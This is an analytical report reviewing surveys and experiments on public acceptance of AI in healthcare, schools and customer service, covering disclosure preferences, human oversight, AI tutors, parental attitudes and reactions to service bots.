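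*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the share of people who think a provider should tell them when AI does various tasks: 81% for making a diagnosis and for analysing scans, 72% for taking notes during an appointment, 64% for ordering prescription refills and 56% for scheduling. This order resembles the order of support in other polls, but a patient who wants to be told that AI reads her scan may still welcome its use. In Britain, King's College London asked whether patients should be told in advance and be able to opt out, and found little difference between tasks. Between 58% and 63% agreed for each of four uses, including summarising an appointment and suggesting diagnoses.

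### Asking a chatbot and being treated with AI

Americans increasingly use AI for their own health questions. In a survey by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 29% said they used AI tools or chatbots at least monthly to find health information and advice, up from 17% two years earlier. Yet in polls for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), the share of adults open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

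The two trends are compatible because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash decides when to ask, what to reveal and whether to believe the answer, but has much less control over the software their hospital buys. Pew Research Center found that 63% of Americans wanted more say over whether AI is used in their healthcare, while 21% were comfortable with how much they had.

The Ohio State poll's absolute figures are somewhat suspect, however. In it, 51% said they had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional, but weeks earlier KFF had found that only 32% of adults had sought physical or mental health information or advice from AI in the past year.

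People may use a chatbot for health advice without trusting it much. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days, a third trusted its accuracy, a third did not and a third were neutral. Only 4% trusted it strongly. KFF found more trust among people who had used AI for physical health advice, 69% of whom trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not used it. Good experiences may build trust, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to try them, and a single poll cannot separate these two effects.

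### What Germans wanted from a hospital AI

Most polls leave people to guess how accurate an AI is and who supervises it. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (2025), spelled this out for 3,030 people in Germany. Each participant read two short stories about a municipal hospital that uses AI to relieve its doctors, one about diagnosis and one about planning treatment. The researchers randomly varied four features:

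- **Autonomy:** the AI works with doctors, who make the decisions and tell the patients, or it decides independently and tells the patients itself.
- **Costs:** over ten years, the costs of diagnosis or treatment halve, stay roughly the same or double.
- **Reliability:** the AI makes wrong decisions less often than doctors, just as often or more often.
- **Transparency:** doctors can trace what the AI does and constantly monitor it, can partly trace it and monitor it from time to time, or can do neither.

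These features combine into 54 versions. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they favoured or opposed this AI, how safe or risky it was for patients, and how likely they would be to receive a personalised diagnosis or treatment. Higher numbers are less favourable on all three scales. For the stories about diagnosis, the table shows by how many points each change worsened the average rating.

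| Change in the story | Support | Risk | Personal care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone, instead of working with doctors | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Costs double, instead of staying the same | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| AI is wrong more often than doctors, instead of equally often | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Doctors cannot trace or monitor the AI, instead of doing both fully | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

An AI that was wrong less often than doctors got 0.70 points more support than one that was wrong as often as they were. Halving the costs made no detectable difference, and support was only 0.18 points lower with partial tracing and occasional monitoring than with full tracing and monitoring. Individual support ratings had a standard deviation of 1.9, so letting the AI decide alone had a small effect (Cohen's d of about 0.2). The effect was about 0.45 for an AI that doctors can neither trace nor monitor.

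Reliability mattered most overall, explaining up to 10.5% of the variation in answers, compared with at most 4.0% for transparency, 1.5% for costs and 1.3% for autonomy. Although transparency has the largest single number in the support column, people barely distinguished between full and partial transparency, while every step in reliability mattered to them. The least and most reliable AI were 1.48 points apart.

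The average rating was 4.3, slightly less favourable than neutral (lower scores are more favourable). This average is a poor guide to views of real systems, because a third of the stories described an AI that was worse than doctors. If the published effects add up, an AI that works with doctors under constant monitoring, costs the same and makes fewer mistakes would score about 2.8, which is clearly favourable. One that decides alone, unmonitored, at double the cost and with more mistakes would score about 6.1. The panel deliberately oversampled immigrants and the researchers did not reweight the answers, so the averages do not represent Germany as a whole. Comparisons between stories are still sound because the stories were varied at random.

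The small effect of autonomy seems inconsistent with the British demand for human checks. One explanation is that the German stories treated monitoring as a separate feature, so an AI could decide alone while doctors watched it constantly. People may want human involvement largely so that somebody would notice a mistake. In an earlier Danish experiment, which Kühne and colleagues summarise, about 1,000 people chose between hypothetical hospitals, and the most important factor was whether physicians were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment planning. Responsibility and monitoring overlap in practice, and neither experiment separates their effects.

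Participants supported diagnosis and treatment almost equally, with averages of 4.3 and 4.4, and the four features had similar effects on both. So when people in an ordinary poll are warier of one clinical use than another, they may partly be guessing that the AI makes more mistakes there or that nobody checks it. This may not apply to psychotherapy, which the experiment did not cover.

### Uniqueness neglect

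Some patients may doubt that a machine will suit them, even if it is accurate on average, because they expect it to miss what is particular about them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) calls this concern uniqueness neglect. In its experiments, people were less willing to use an automated provider than a human one, and those who considered themselves more unusual resisted more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

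It also disappeared when participants considered care for someone else. If people had objected only because they thought the machine inaccurate, they should have rejected it for others as well. Being less fussy about other people's healthcare could also explain this result, but not why a personalised description helped.

Participants in Mathur and colleagues' survey were more positive about services being available to others than about using them themselves. Uniqueness neglect probably explains only a little of this gap, which was almost as large for hospital directions, which are the same for everyone, as for the distress alert, even though people differ in how they show distress.

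The German experiment partly tests uniqueness neglect, since one question was about care personalised to "you and your personal characteristics". Participants expected care to be less personal when the AI decided alone, in line with the earlier finding about AI that supports a doctor. However, a higher error rate had about twice as large an effect (0.74 points against 0.35), although frequent mistakes need not make care impersonal. Kühne and colleagues conclude that people form one general attitude to the AI, which affects their answers about support, risk and personal care. If so, part of what looks like worry about being unique may be worry about mistakes. The test is only partial because uniqueness neglect is a claim about the difference between human and machine, and the experiment had no version with a human doctor alone.

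Many people in Britain apparently expect good healthcare with AI but worse relationships between patients and their healthcare providers. In a King's College London survey, 42% expected AI to improve "the quality of healthcare for people like you" over the next ten years, while 25% expected it to make it worse. For patients' personal relationships with their providers, 22% expected improvement and 49% expected deterioration.

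### Embarrassing symptoms

A chatbot cannot raise an eyebrow, so one might expect people to prefer it for anything embarrassing. Polls of users give this idea some support, but the size of the effect depends on the question:

- Pew Research Center found that 35% of American chatbot users use them to get health information they are "uncomfortable talking about".
- Among Americans who had used AI for health in the past year, KFF found that 36% gave feeling more comfortable looking up health topics privately as a major reason.
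- In West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which draws on the Gallup survey, 18% of recent health users gave being "too embarrassed to talk to a person" as a reason.
- When King's College London asked British health users for their top three reasons, 25% chose wanting an anonymous way to discuss their concerns, and 10% chose discomfort with discussing them with a professional.

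More people evidently like privacy than are too embarrassed to see a doctor. Everyone in the four polls already used chatbots, so the results cannot show what other people would do.

In a British vignette experiment, 402 adults imagined having symptoms of a condition that the researchers classed as embarrassing, such as irritable bowel syndrome or pain during sex, and then of one classed as stigmatising, such as diabetes or HIV. Each time, they chose between a doctor and a chatbot for a first consultation. The doctor was the majority choice for each of the eight conditions studied. About 66% of participants chose the doctor both times, 12% chose the chatbot both times, and 22% chose each once.

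People considering an embarrassing condition chose the chatbot more often if the symptoms were sexual. The published statistics imply that about 36% did so, compared with about 13% if the symptoms were not sexual. For stigmatising conditions, the corresponding difference was about eight percentage points, which could be due to chance. The experiment found no significant difference between embarrassing and stigmatising conditions overall, but every participant saw the embarrassing one first, so the order could have hidden or distorted an effect.

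Participants expected seeing a doctor to be more embarrassing and stressful than using a chatbot, but also more accurate, reassuring, trustworthy and confidential. For most people, these advantages outweighed the embarrassment. The study dates from around 2023, when chatbots were much weaker. Participants also had to choose one or the other, whereas people commonly ask a chatbot first and a doctor afterwards. Those who preferred the chatbot expected to seek advice earlier because of it, which could matter more for their health than which adviser they like best.

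### Voice assistants, digital humans and official endorsement

*Exploring acceptability of AI-enabled voice assistants and digital AI humans in healthcare* (Miles, Pinckard and colleagues, 2025) reports a British survey of 472 adults about voice assistants and digital humans, which are animated characters that imitate human appearance and conversation. When asked whether they would use a voice assistant for healthcare, 43% answered "probably will" and 16% "definitely will". Attitudes to digital humans averaged 2.19 on a scale from 1 (most favourable) to 5. The two measures are too different to show which kind of agent people preferred.

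Miles and colleagues recruited through a university's student portal and social media, and the average participant was about 30, so the results probably overstate public acceptance of the technology. Only 44% of participants from ethnic minorities were willing to use a voice assistant for healthcare, compared with 64% of white participants. People who considered it important to talk to doctors face to face were more favourable to digital humans than those who did not. The researchers suggest that an animated face preserves something of an in-person consultation, though nobody in the survey had to choose between the animation and a doctor.

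When asked whether they would use a voice assistant if the National Health Service endorsed it, 71% of respondents said yes and 24% said maybe. In general, 59% were willing to use one, but the 12-point difference is not a reliable measure of the endorsement's effect because the two questions offered different answers, and the general one had no "maybe". An experiment that mentioned the endorsement to a random half of the participants would have measured its effect.

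### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Official approval can also come before anyone knows what the public thinks. In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

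A doctor therefore approves the fiftieth patient's treatment, but the five-thousandth patient of the same service may get a cream that no doctor ever reviews. Based on the German experiment, support would fall by about 0.6 points out of 7 if an AI went from working with doctors under constant monitoring to deciding alone under occasional monitoring. The drop may well be smaller for acne creams than for hospital diagnosis.

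The narrow scope fits what some people say they would accept. King's College London asked people when, if ever, they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional reviewing them. The survey found that 27% would be comfortable for minor or non-urgent conditions only, and 23% once AI had proved as accurate as professionals. But 36% wanted a professional to review every decision. In the American poll by Verasight, medicines were the area people most often reserved for humans.

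The staged review could provide some of the proof of accuracy that people ask for. However, if physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 500 cases, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at 95% confidence. Utah's approval is not evidence that its residents support the idea. High enrolment would not show that either, because the people who sign up want acne treatment and don't mind getting it from a machine.

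## Education: what parents, students and teachers accept

An adult in Utah can decide for herself whether to get an acne cream from an AI, but a twelve-year-old whose school has bought an AI tutor usually can't choose whether to use it. Adults decide for her, and she has to attend the lesson. It may take years to find out whether the tutor taught her to think or did the thinking for her.

A father could reasonably welcome an AI maths tutor on the family tablet but object to the same program in his daughter's school. At home, he chooses the program and can watch her use it, and she can stop if she hates it. At school, he may not know she is using it, and she would have to miss maths to avoid it.

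The delay before anyone sees an AI tutor's effects is a problem both at home and at school. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that only gave tutor-style guidance avoided the harm. Students, and parents who see the finished homework, can therefore be happy with a tool that is setting the students back. By contrast, a lost hospital visitor finds out within minutes whether a robot sent her to the right ward. A parent can delete a bad tutor as soon as they notice the damage, but by the time a school notices, a whole year group may have used it.

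### Tutoring, lesson plans and homework

In June 2025, pollsters telephoned 1,005 American adults and asked whether they supported four uses of AI in schools. PDK International's *CTE Programs, Student Belonging, School Safety, and Addressing Teacher Shortages are Priorities* (2025) reports the results alongside those from the year before.

| Use of AI | Support in 2024 | Support in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
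| Tutoring students | 65% | 60% |
| Practice for standardised tests | 64% | 54% |
| Helping teachers prepare lesson plans | 62% | 49% |
| Helping students prepare homework | 43% | 38% |

In healthcare, support generally falls as the AI's work gets closer to the patient. But tutoring, in which the AI deals directly with the child, is more popular here than lesson planning, which the child never sees. Perhaps people see a tutor as an extra that many families could not otherwise afford, and lesson planning as something they already pay teachers to do. The description of tutoring, "via interactive computer applications", may also have reminded them of practice software that schools have used for years.

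The fall in support since 2024 is less certain than the order of the four uses. Prothero (2025), in *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds*, reports that Gallup ran the earlier polls but a university centre ran the 2025 one, so a change of method may explain part of the drop. If both polls had about 1,000 respondents, chance could also produce a difference of around four points. The drop for lesson plans is much larger than that, but the drops for tutoring and homework are not. Many respondents chose "support" or "oppose" over the "strongly" options, which suggests they could still change their minds.

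Many teachers already use AI for tasks where public support for it has fallen. In an Ipsos survey (2026), 62% of American schoolteachers had used AI for their job. Of these, 69% had used it to create quizzes, study guides or other materials (about 43% of all teachers), and 52% to plan lessons (about 32% of all teachers). Some may have felt obliged to use it. In a May 2026 poll of 2,002 registered voters, 81% were concerned about teachers being pressured to use technology and AI that had not been proved to improve learning (The Century Foundation, *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools*, 2026).

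Students use AI for schoolwork more than many adults would like. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports from the same survey that 54% used them for schoolwork. In the Century Foundation's poll, 85% of voters were concerned about students completing assignments with AI without learning the material.

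Young people are not especially enthusiastic either. Gallup found that about half of Generation Z used AI at least weekly, but their enthusiasm was declining and their scepticism rising (Walsh, 2026, *Frustration, Skepticism*). Students may use a chatbot because it is convenient or because their classmates do, and still think it is bad for them.

### Grading, admissions and counselling

The four uses in the PDK poll do not include grading, admissions or counselling, where AI could do more lasting harm to a student.

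The closest evidence on grading is about whether parents want to be told when AI is used. The National Parents Union (2026), an American advocacy group, surveyed 1,527 parents of public school students in May and June. Of these parents, 84% thought schools should disclose whether and how staff use AI, "e.g., for lesson plans, materials, grading, or school schedules or policies". Because the question groups grading with other uses, it doesn't show whether parents mind an AI marking an essay. Slightly more parents wanted to know if their child would use AI at school (88%) or if the school would share the child's information or assignments with AI (87%). The similar shares suggest that parents want disclosure in general, whatever they think of the particular use.

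The stakes of grading also vary widely. A teacher can correct a wrong mark on a weekly quiz the next day, but a wrong mark on a final exam can make a student lose a university place. A poll question about "AI grading" in general would combine the two.

In university admissions, even defining a mistake is difficult. In the German hospital experiment, people cared most about whether the AI made wrong decisions more or less often than doctors. A hospital can often check a diagnosis against what later happens to the patient, but a university never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done there. An admissions office would therefore struggle to show that its AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff, and applicants might care more about being able to appeal to a person. This is a guess based on a hospital study and would need to be tested with applicants and their parents.

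Pew Research Center found that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, which is nearly one in five of those who use chatbots at all. This was presumably mostly private use of general chatbots, so it is weak evidence of whether students would accept an AI counsellor provided by their school. They might worry more about who reads their conversations with a school's chatbot.

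In the National Parents Union survey, 83% of parents said the law should require chatbots to let parents see their child's conversations, and 90% wanted an alert if the child discussed harmful or illegal behaviour. Only 5% opposed the alert. As with the device that reports an elderly parent's fall, these answers come from the people who would do the monitoring. A teenager who turns to a chatbot because she cannot talk to her parents may stop using it if they can read everything, but an alert about self-harm could save her life. An agent that looked for unhappy students in class would involve the same conflict, even though those students had not asked for help. European Union law largely forbids such agents.

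Parents also know only partly how their teenagers use chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey, about half of parents thought their teenager used them, 13 percentage points below the share of teenagers who said they did. Roughly four in ten parents had never discussed chatbots with their teenager. So even at home, many parents have not given informed consent. In the National Parents Union survey, 81% wanted a law requiring minors to get a parent's permission before using a chatbot.

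### Parents who want a pause and parents who want AI lessons

In early September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted AI. New York City banned it up to eighth grade (age 13 or 14) for the school year and blocked companion chatbots for all students, while Los Angeles banned all students from using AI. In a YouGov survey of 2,000 parents that July for the Institute for Family Studies, 75% supported a pause in introducing AI into schools and 25% opposed it (*Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1*, 2026). Terry (2026), in *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools*, adds that 56% wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely and another quarter wanted to reduce it.

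The National Parents Union reached almost the opposite conclusion in September. It found that 77% of parents wanted public schools to teach students to use AI tools effectively and 85% wanted them to teach AI safety, according to Rubin's *Survey*, an article for the news site EdSurge.

A parent can consistently want both a pause and AI lessons, since a school can teach children about AI without yet using AI to teach them. If both polls describe the same population, at least 52% of parents must hold both views, because the 75% who wanted a pause and the 77% who wanted lessons add up to 152%. The 77% is harder to reconcile with the 56% who wanted a complete block. By the same arithmetic, at least 33% of parents would want schools to teach the effective use of AI and also stop students from using it. Some may have meant that children should learn about AI in class without using it. More probably,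 many parents have no settled policy in mind and agree with any proposal that sounds sensible when a pollster presents it.

Both sponsors also present their results in ways that favour their own side. The institute's percentages for and against a pause add up to 100, so its published result has no category for undecided parents. The National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) cites the finding that only 1% of parents want no screen time at all for learning as evidence that parents don't want bans. But a parent can be content with spreadsheets and educational videos and still want chatbots out of the classroom. When the group asked about AI, parents split 46% to 41% on whether it helps or hurts.

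When the Century Foundation asked voters to choose among three options, 49% wanted schools to keep technology and AI to a minimum under government rules, 28% wanted schools to embrace, under such rules, what was proven to boost learning, and 23% wanted schools to decide for themselves. Since the question covered technology as well as AI, some of the 49% may have been thinking of laptops rather than AI.

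Some of the resistance may come from parents being left out of the decision. In Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey for IBM of 1,029 parents and 1,019 educators, 77% of parents thought they should have a role in how schools teach their children about AI, but only 20% said they had clear guidance about it. Data sharing is another concern, and 68% of adults in the PDK poll opposed sharing student data, such as grades and personal information, with AI software. Parents who install an AI tutor at home also share their child's data, but they at least know which company receives it.

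### The tutor that students seldom asked

Opinion polls about AI tutors mostly record the views of adults. Two large trials show how students used them, although both were designed to measure learning.

Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. They randomly chose which grades in each school would use it. Students who were behind in maths already had to attend small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In the chosen grades, they spent these sessions on Khan Academy, where they could open Khanmigo with one click. The tutor asked questions and offered hints but did not give answers.

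In the second year, the researchers matched 563 students' messages to their exercises. Nearly all the students (96%) wrote to the tutor at least once. But the median student sent nothing on two-thirds of practice days, and contacted the tutor in only 17% of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages, 39% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students also asked for jokes, raps and essays.

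These records do not show that the students disliked the tutor. Several other explanations fit them:

- A teacher or specialist led each group of about four to eight students, so a stuck student could ask a person.
- Asking a good question is difficult for someone who does not understand the problem. *One Click Away* mentions that Khan Academy's leaders had noticed this difficulty.
- Some students wanted the answer and not a lesson. One complained that there was no point in redoing a question already marked wrong.
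- Avoiding help is common among struggling students, whoever offers it.

In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and the researchers detected no change in how often students used the chat. The effort of opening it was therefore probably not the main obstacle to using it.

Students who wanted the answer may have objected to being coached more than to AI. Over half of American teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, and most general chatbots will solve the problem for them. A student who ignores Khanmigo and then asks another chatbot for the solution is willing to use AI, but not as a coach. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for keen students, but that most students did not use it as a tutor.

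Adults can also cause low use of AI tutors. K-12 Dive reports that Indiana supported AI tutoring at 112 schools in 2023–24, but use was lower than the schools had requested, partly because the launch was rushed and some schools completed their training late. LA School Report describes another programme in which students were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another. This suggests that many sessions hardly took place, so the low use may not mean that students rejected the tutor.

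### Lessons with Gemini in Sierra Leone

Students used AI much more when teachers built lessons around it. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned half of the 48 maths classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced each topic and wrote the opening prompts. Students then worked in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, before a class discussion.

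The target was 12 hours, and 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached it. The classes averaged about 15 hours because many teachers went beyond what the researchers asked. About 97% of messages were on topic. Conversations aimed at simply getting a solution made up 25% of messages in the first week, but 1% to 6% from the third week onwards. Students may have learned that Gemini would not just give them answers, or their teachers may have become better at writing prompts. Either way, a survey in the first week would have reached students before they had worked out what the tool was for.

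The 69% reflects attendance more than enthusiasm, because the researchers calculated hours of use mainly from attendance records, and students who were present had little choice about taking part. The extra hours, which nobody required, are better evidence that the teachers approved.

Evidence about the students' feelings comes from their teachers, who joined four focus groups after the trial. Eight teachers described excitement about the technology, and one had "seen children rushing to attend classes". Eleven relayed requests to extend Gemini to more students. The students seem to have been enthusiastic, but part of their enthusiasm may have been for the tablets and the computer lab, and nine weeks is too short for the novelty to wear off. The teachers were also talking to the people who had supplied the tool.

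Students may well accept AI tutors when teachers lead the lesson, but the trials differed in too many other ways to prove it. The Tennessee students were behind in maths, worked alone and had the tutor for up to two years. In Sierra Leone, whole classes took part, working in pairs for about two months. A fair test would randomly assign classes in the same schools to teacher-led or optional use of the same tutor, and ask students what they thought of it.

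The researchers in the Sierra Leone trial obtained consent from parents and teachers, and assent (a child's own agreement) from every student who took part. This is standard in research, but a school that buys an AI tutor may ask neither the parents nor the child.

### Young children and robots

*Robot Voices in Daily Life* (Schreibelmayr and Mara, 2022) cites older cross-national surveys in which only 3–4% of Europeans wanted the care of children or the elderly to be a priority use of robots. The rest were not necessarily opposed, because someone can accept robots in care and still think that space exploration or manufacturing should come first.

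In a laboratory experiment, 165 people each listened to one of five voices that supposedly belonged to a robot. They were less willing to accept the voices for care and companionship than for uses such as information and navigation. In the social roles, they found the most human-sounding voice more acceptable than the other four. However, participants never saw a robot, and when asked about care in general, they may have thought of elderly patients more than toddlers.

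Newer American evidence also suggests reluctance. In Friis and Riley's survey, respondents rejected AI childcare workers. The National Parents Union found that 11% of parents wanted to ban screens for students up to second grade (age seven or eight), while 78% preferred to limit them. The American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, wants elementary schools to ban AI tools that children use directly.

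In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 72% of parents with a child in high school supported a pause, compared with 75% of all parents. This suggests that parents' worries are not mainly about small children. However, the question was about schools in general, so some parents of teenagers may have been thinking of younger children.

None of these polls or trials varied the stakes or the physical form of a school agent on its own. Students in Tennessee and Sierra Leone all used tutors on screens for ordinary practice. Researchers have compared robots with tablets in training for autistic children, but that is closer to therapy than to a maths lesson. To separate the effects of stakes and form, an experimenter could describe the same reading assessor to parents as either a tablet program or a small robot, and say that its result either selects the next exercise or decides whether the child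 repeats the year. Children could try both the tablet and the robot and give their own answers, at least for the exercises.

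## Customer service and public services

Shops and public offices use similar chatbots to answer questions and book appointments, but researchers have studied the commercial ones far more. A shopper who dislikes a company's chatbot can often buy elsewhere, but someone applying for a benefit usually has only one office to deal with. A pupil also can't walk out of a lesson with an AI tutor.

### Robots and human staff in shops, hotels and restaurants

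*The Robot–Human Paradox* (Santini, Lim and colleagues, 2025) combined 62 experiments with 19,668 participants in total. Each experiment compared customers' reactions to service from a robot and from a person. "Robot" here includes agents that communicate through a chat window.

Customers felt less positive about service from a robot than from a person (d = −0.35). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average customer served by a robot felt less positive than about 64% of those served by a person. Customers also had less intention to use or buy the robot's service (d = −0.17), but they were about equally satisfied with it (d = −0.06, a difference that could be due to chance).

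The results behind these averages vary widely, and 90% to 96% of that variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The table shows how the effect on customers' intentions depended on the kind of service and robot.

| Feature | Little or no penalty for robots | Larger penalty for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | Embarrassing: −0.01 | Not embarrassing: −0.55 |
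| Purpose | Practical: 0.00 | For pleasure: −0.26 |
| Complexity | Simple: −0.06 | Complex: −0.32 |
| Industry | Electronics and retail: −0.02 | Hospitality and healthcare: −0.33 |
| Robot's design | Humanlike: −0.01 | Not humanlike: −0.24 |

A robot that finds the right phone charger should therefore meet less resistance than one that helps a couple plan an anniversary dinner. Santini and colleagues write in their summary that robots "outperform" people in embarrassing and practical encounters, but their figures show only that robots did about as well as people.

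The embarrassment figures also look odd. If all the comparisons count about equally, roughly 70% of them would have to involve embarrassing encounters to produce the overall effect of −0.17. That is a large share for research on ordinary services, so the result may depend on how loosely the researchers applied the label "embarrassing". The table also mostly compares different experiments, so other differences between them could explain part of any gap.

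### Competence, warmth and people in the queue

*Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) extended an earlier meta-analysis of robots, chatbots and algorithms to 354 studies. Customers saw automated agents as somewhat less competent than human staff (a d of about 0.27, converted from the published correlation), less warm (0.52) and much less humanlike (1.5).

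An agent may not have to seem human to seem warm or competent. A statistical model in which customers judge humanlikeness, warmth and competence in parallel fitted the data much better than one in which impressions of warmth and competence depend on humanlikeness. But few of the studies measured humanlikeness together with other reactions, so this conclusion is tentative. If it is right, a hotel could make its check-in robot more acceptable by having it find bookings reliably, without making it look more human.

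The gap in competence disappeared for tasks that could hurt customers' self-esteem or make them uncomfortable, and shrank for tasks that could turn out badly, such as financial advice. A doctoral thesis summarised by SERVSIG (2026), a network of service researchers, found that customers feel less judged by a robot when they buy a stigmatised product, receive corrective feedback or admit a mistake, which may explain the first result.

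They may still prefer a person to the robot. Most people in the British experiment on embarrassing symptoms chose a doctor, whom they expected to be more accurate. But accuracy matters less when a customer already knows which cream she wants and only has to pay for it.

The presence of other customers can widen these gaps. The competence gap was about 0.9 when bystanders could see the customer and 0.3 when they could not, and the warmth gap doubled from about 0.4 to 0.8. Miederer and colleagues suggest that an audience makes people clumsier with an unfamiliar machine, and that they then blame the machine. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it, and tasks with bystanders may differ in other ways too. Still, a pharmacy robot that asks about a rash aloud in front of other customers probably no longer spares the patient embarrassment.

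### The suspicion that bots serve the company

Warmth in this research includes both friendliness and good intentions. A customer may wonder, for example, whether a sales chatbot is recommending the best product or the most profitable one.

In *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) investigated a related suspicion, that companies use bots to save money at their customers' expense. At a coffee shop in the Netherlands, some customers ordered from a humanoid robot called Pepper and others from a person. Those who ordered from Pepper were 8.8% less satisfied and less likely to recommend the shop, according to *How to get people to like your chatbot*, an article in the marketing newsletter Science Says.

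A robot and a barista never provide the same service, so the robot may have been worse at taking orders. Online, the researchers could keep the service constant and change only what customers believed about it. They told some participants that their chatbot was a human, according to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023). Believing they were dealing with a bot was enough to lower people's ratings, whether or not it was one. In one online experiment, the drop was about 8.5%.

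To find out why, the researchers also asked participants what they thought of the company. Participants tended to believe that it had automated the service for its own benefit, and this belief accounted for their lower ratings. Two further tests tried to remove the reason for the suspicion:

- **Sharing the savings:** when customers of the bot got a 20% discount, their ratings were within half a percent of those from customers who dealt with a human at full price.
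- **Better service:** when the bot was clearly faster than the human and just as accurate, customers rated it higher than the human.

The effect of the discount fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Most people would like 20% off, and that could make up for a dislike of bots unrelated to the company's motives. A stricter test would also offer the discount to customers served by a human. If suspicion of the company is the problem, the discount should improve ratings of the bot more than ratings of the human. The effect of the faster bot is also hard to interpret, because people like quick service whatever they think of the company.

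The measured beliefs are therefore the more direct evidence, though someone who dislikes talking to a bot may look for a reason afterwards and settle on the company's greed. The cost-cutting explanation is probably partly right, but the experiments don't establish how much it explains.

Customers who suspect that companies use AI to save money are often right. Hertz, the car rental company, handles half of its phone interactions with an AI voice and has cut its cost per call by more than half, according to Fortune's *Almost 80% of Americans Prefer Human Agents* (2026). Customers may be worse off as a result, or they may benefit from lower prices or shorter waits. A caller can notice a shorter wait but can't tell whether her rental would otherwise have cost more.

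Castelo thought in 2023 that many service bots were "honestly pretty crappy" and often just transferred people to a human. AI has improved a lot since then, so more companies could now offer a bot that is clearly better than their call centre. Yet in a survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, respondents were about three times as likely to use outside AI tools as a company's own chatbot to resolve a service problem (Gibson, 2026, *Customers prefer third-party GenAI to chatbots*). These customers evidently don't object to AI as such. They may find the outside tools more capable, or trust them more because the company doesn't control them. However, outside chatbots can only explain how to get a refund, not issue one as a company's own chatbot can.

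### Wanting a way to reach a person

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 2,122 American adults in 2026 where people should have a legal right to deal with a human. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports the share in favour for each situation:

| Situation | Want a legal right to a human |
|---|---|
| Government | 73% |
| Essential services | 74% |
| Education | 74% |
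| Legal proceedings | 76% |
| Medical and mental health care | 79% |
| When an AI "decides against you" | 79% |

Support was also high among people who use AI every day or view it positively. These people may be happy for a chatbot to change a delivery date but still want to speak to a person when a parcel goes missing.

The similar percentages are harder to interpret. Americans may want a human almost equally in every setting, or many may agree with any proposal that sounds sensible, as parents seemed to do in the polls about AI in schools. Either way, the poll is little help in ranking the settings.

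In the same survey that produced the finding on outside AI tools, Gartner (2026) found that 87% of customers consider it essential that companies offer access to a human when they use generative AI for customer service. Gartner sells advice to the managers who run service departments, so its figure deserves more caution than the university's, but the two broadly agree.

Some banking decisions have much higher stakes than a late parcel. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten of the 5,154 American adults surveyed in July 2026 would let AI make the final decision on a loan without human supervision. This does not show what they think of a chatbot that tells them their balance or blocks a lost card.

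In the same survey, 76% wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and in the Johns Hopkins poll, 75% wanted to be told when they are interacting with AI. However, the experiments by Castelo and colleagues suggest that customers give lower ratings to the same service once they know it comes from a bot. A company that discloses its chatbot may therefore get worse reviews for doing what most people want. That is a reason to improve the chatbot, but it does not justify presenting it as human.

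### Chatbots in public offices

Americans don't expect much from AI in government. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a poll of 1,330 adults, 24% expected AI to have a positive effect on the government's effectiveness and efficiency over the next ten years, 31% expected a negative effect, 28% expected an equal mixture, and 17% were not sure. The question was broad enough to cover uses as different as tax audits and parking-permit chatbots.

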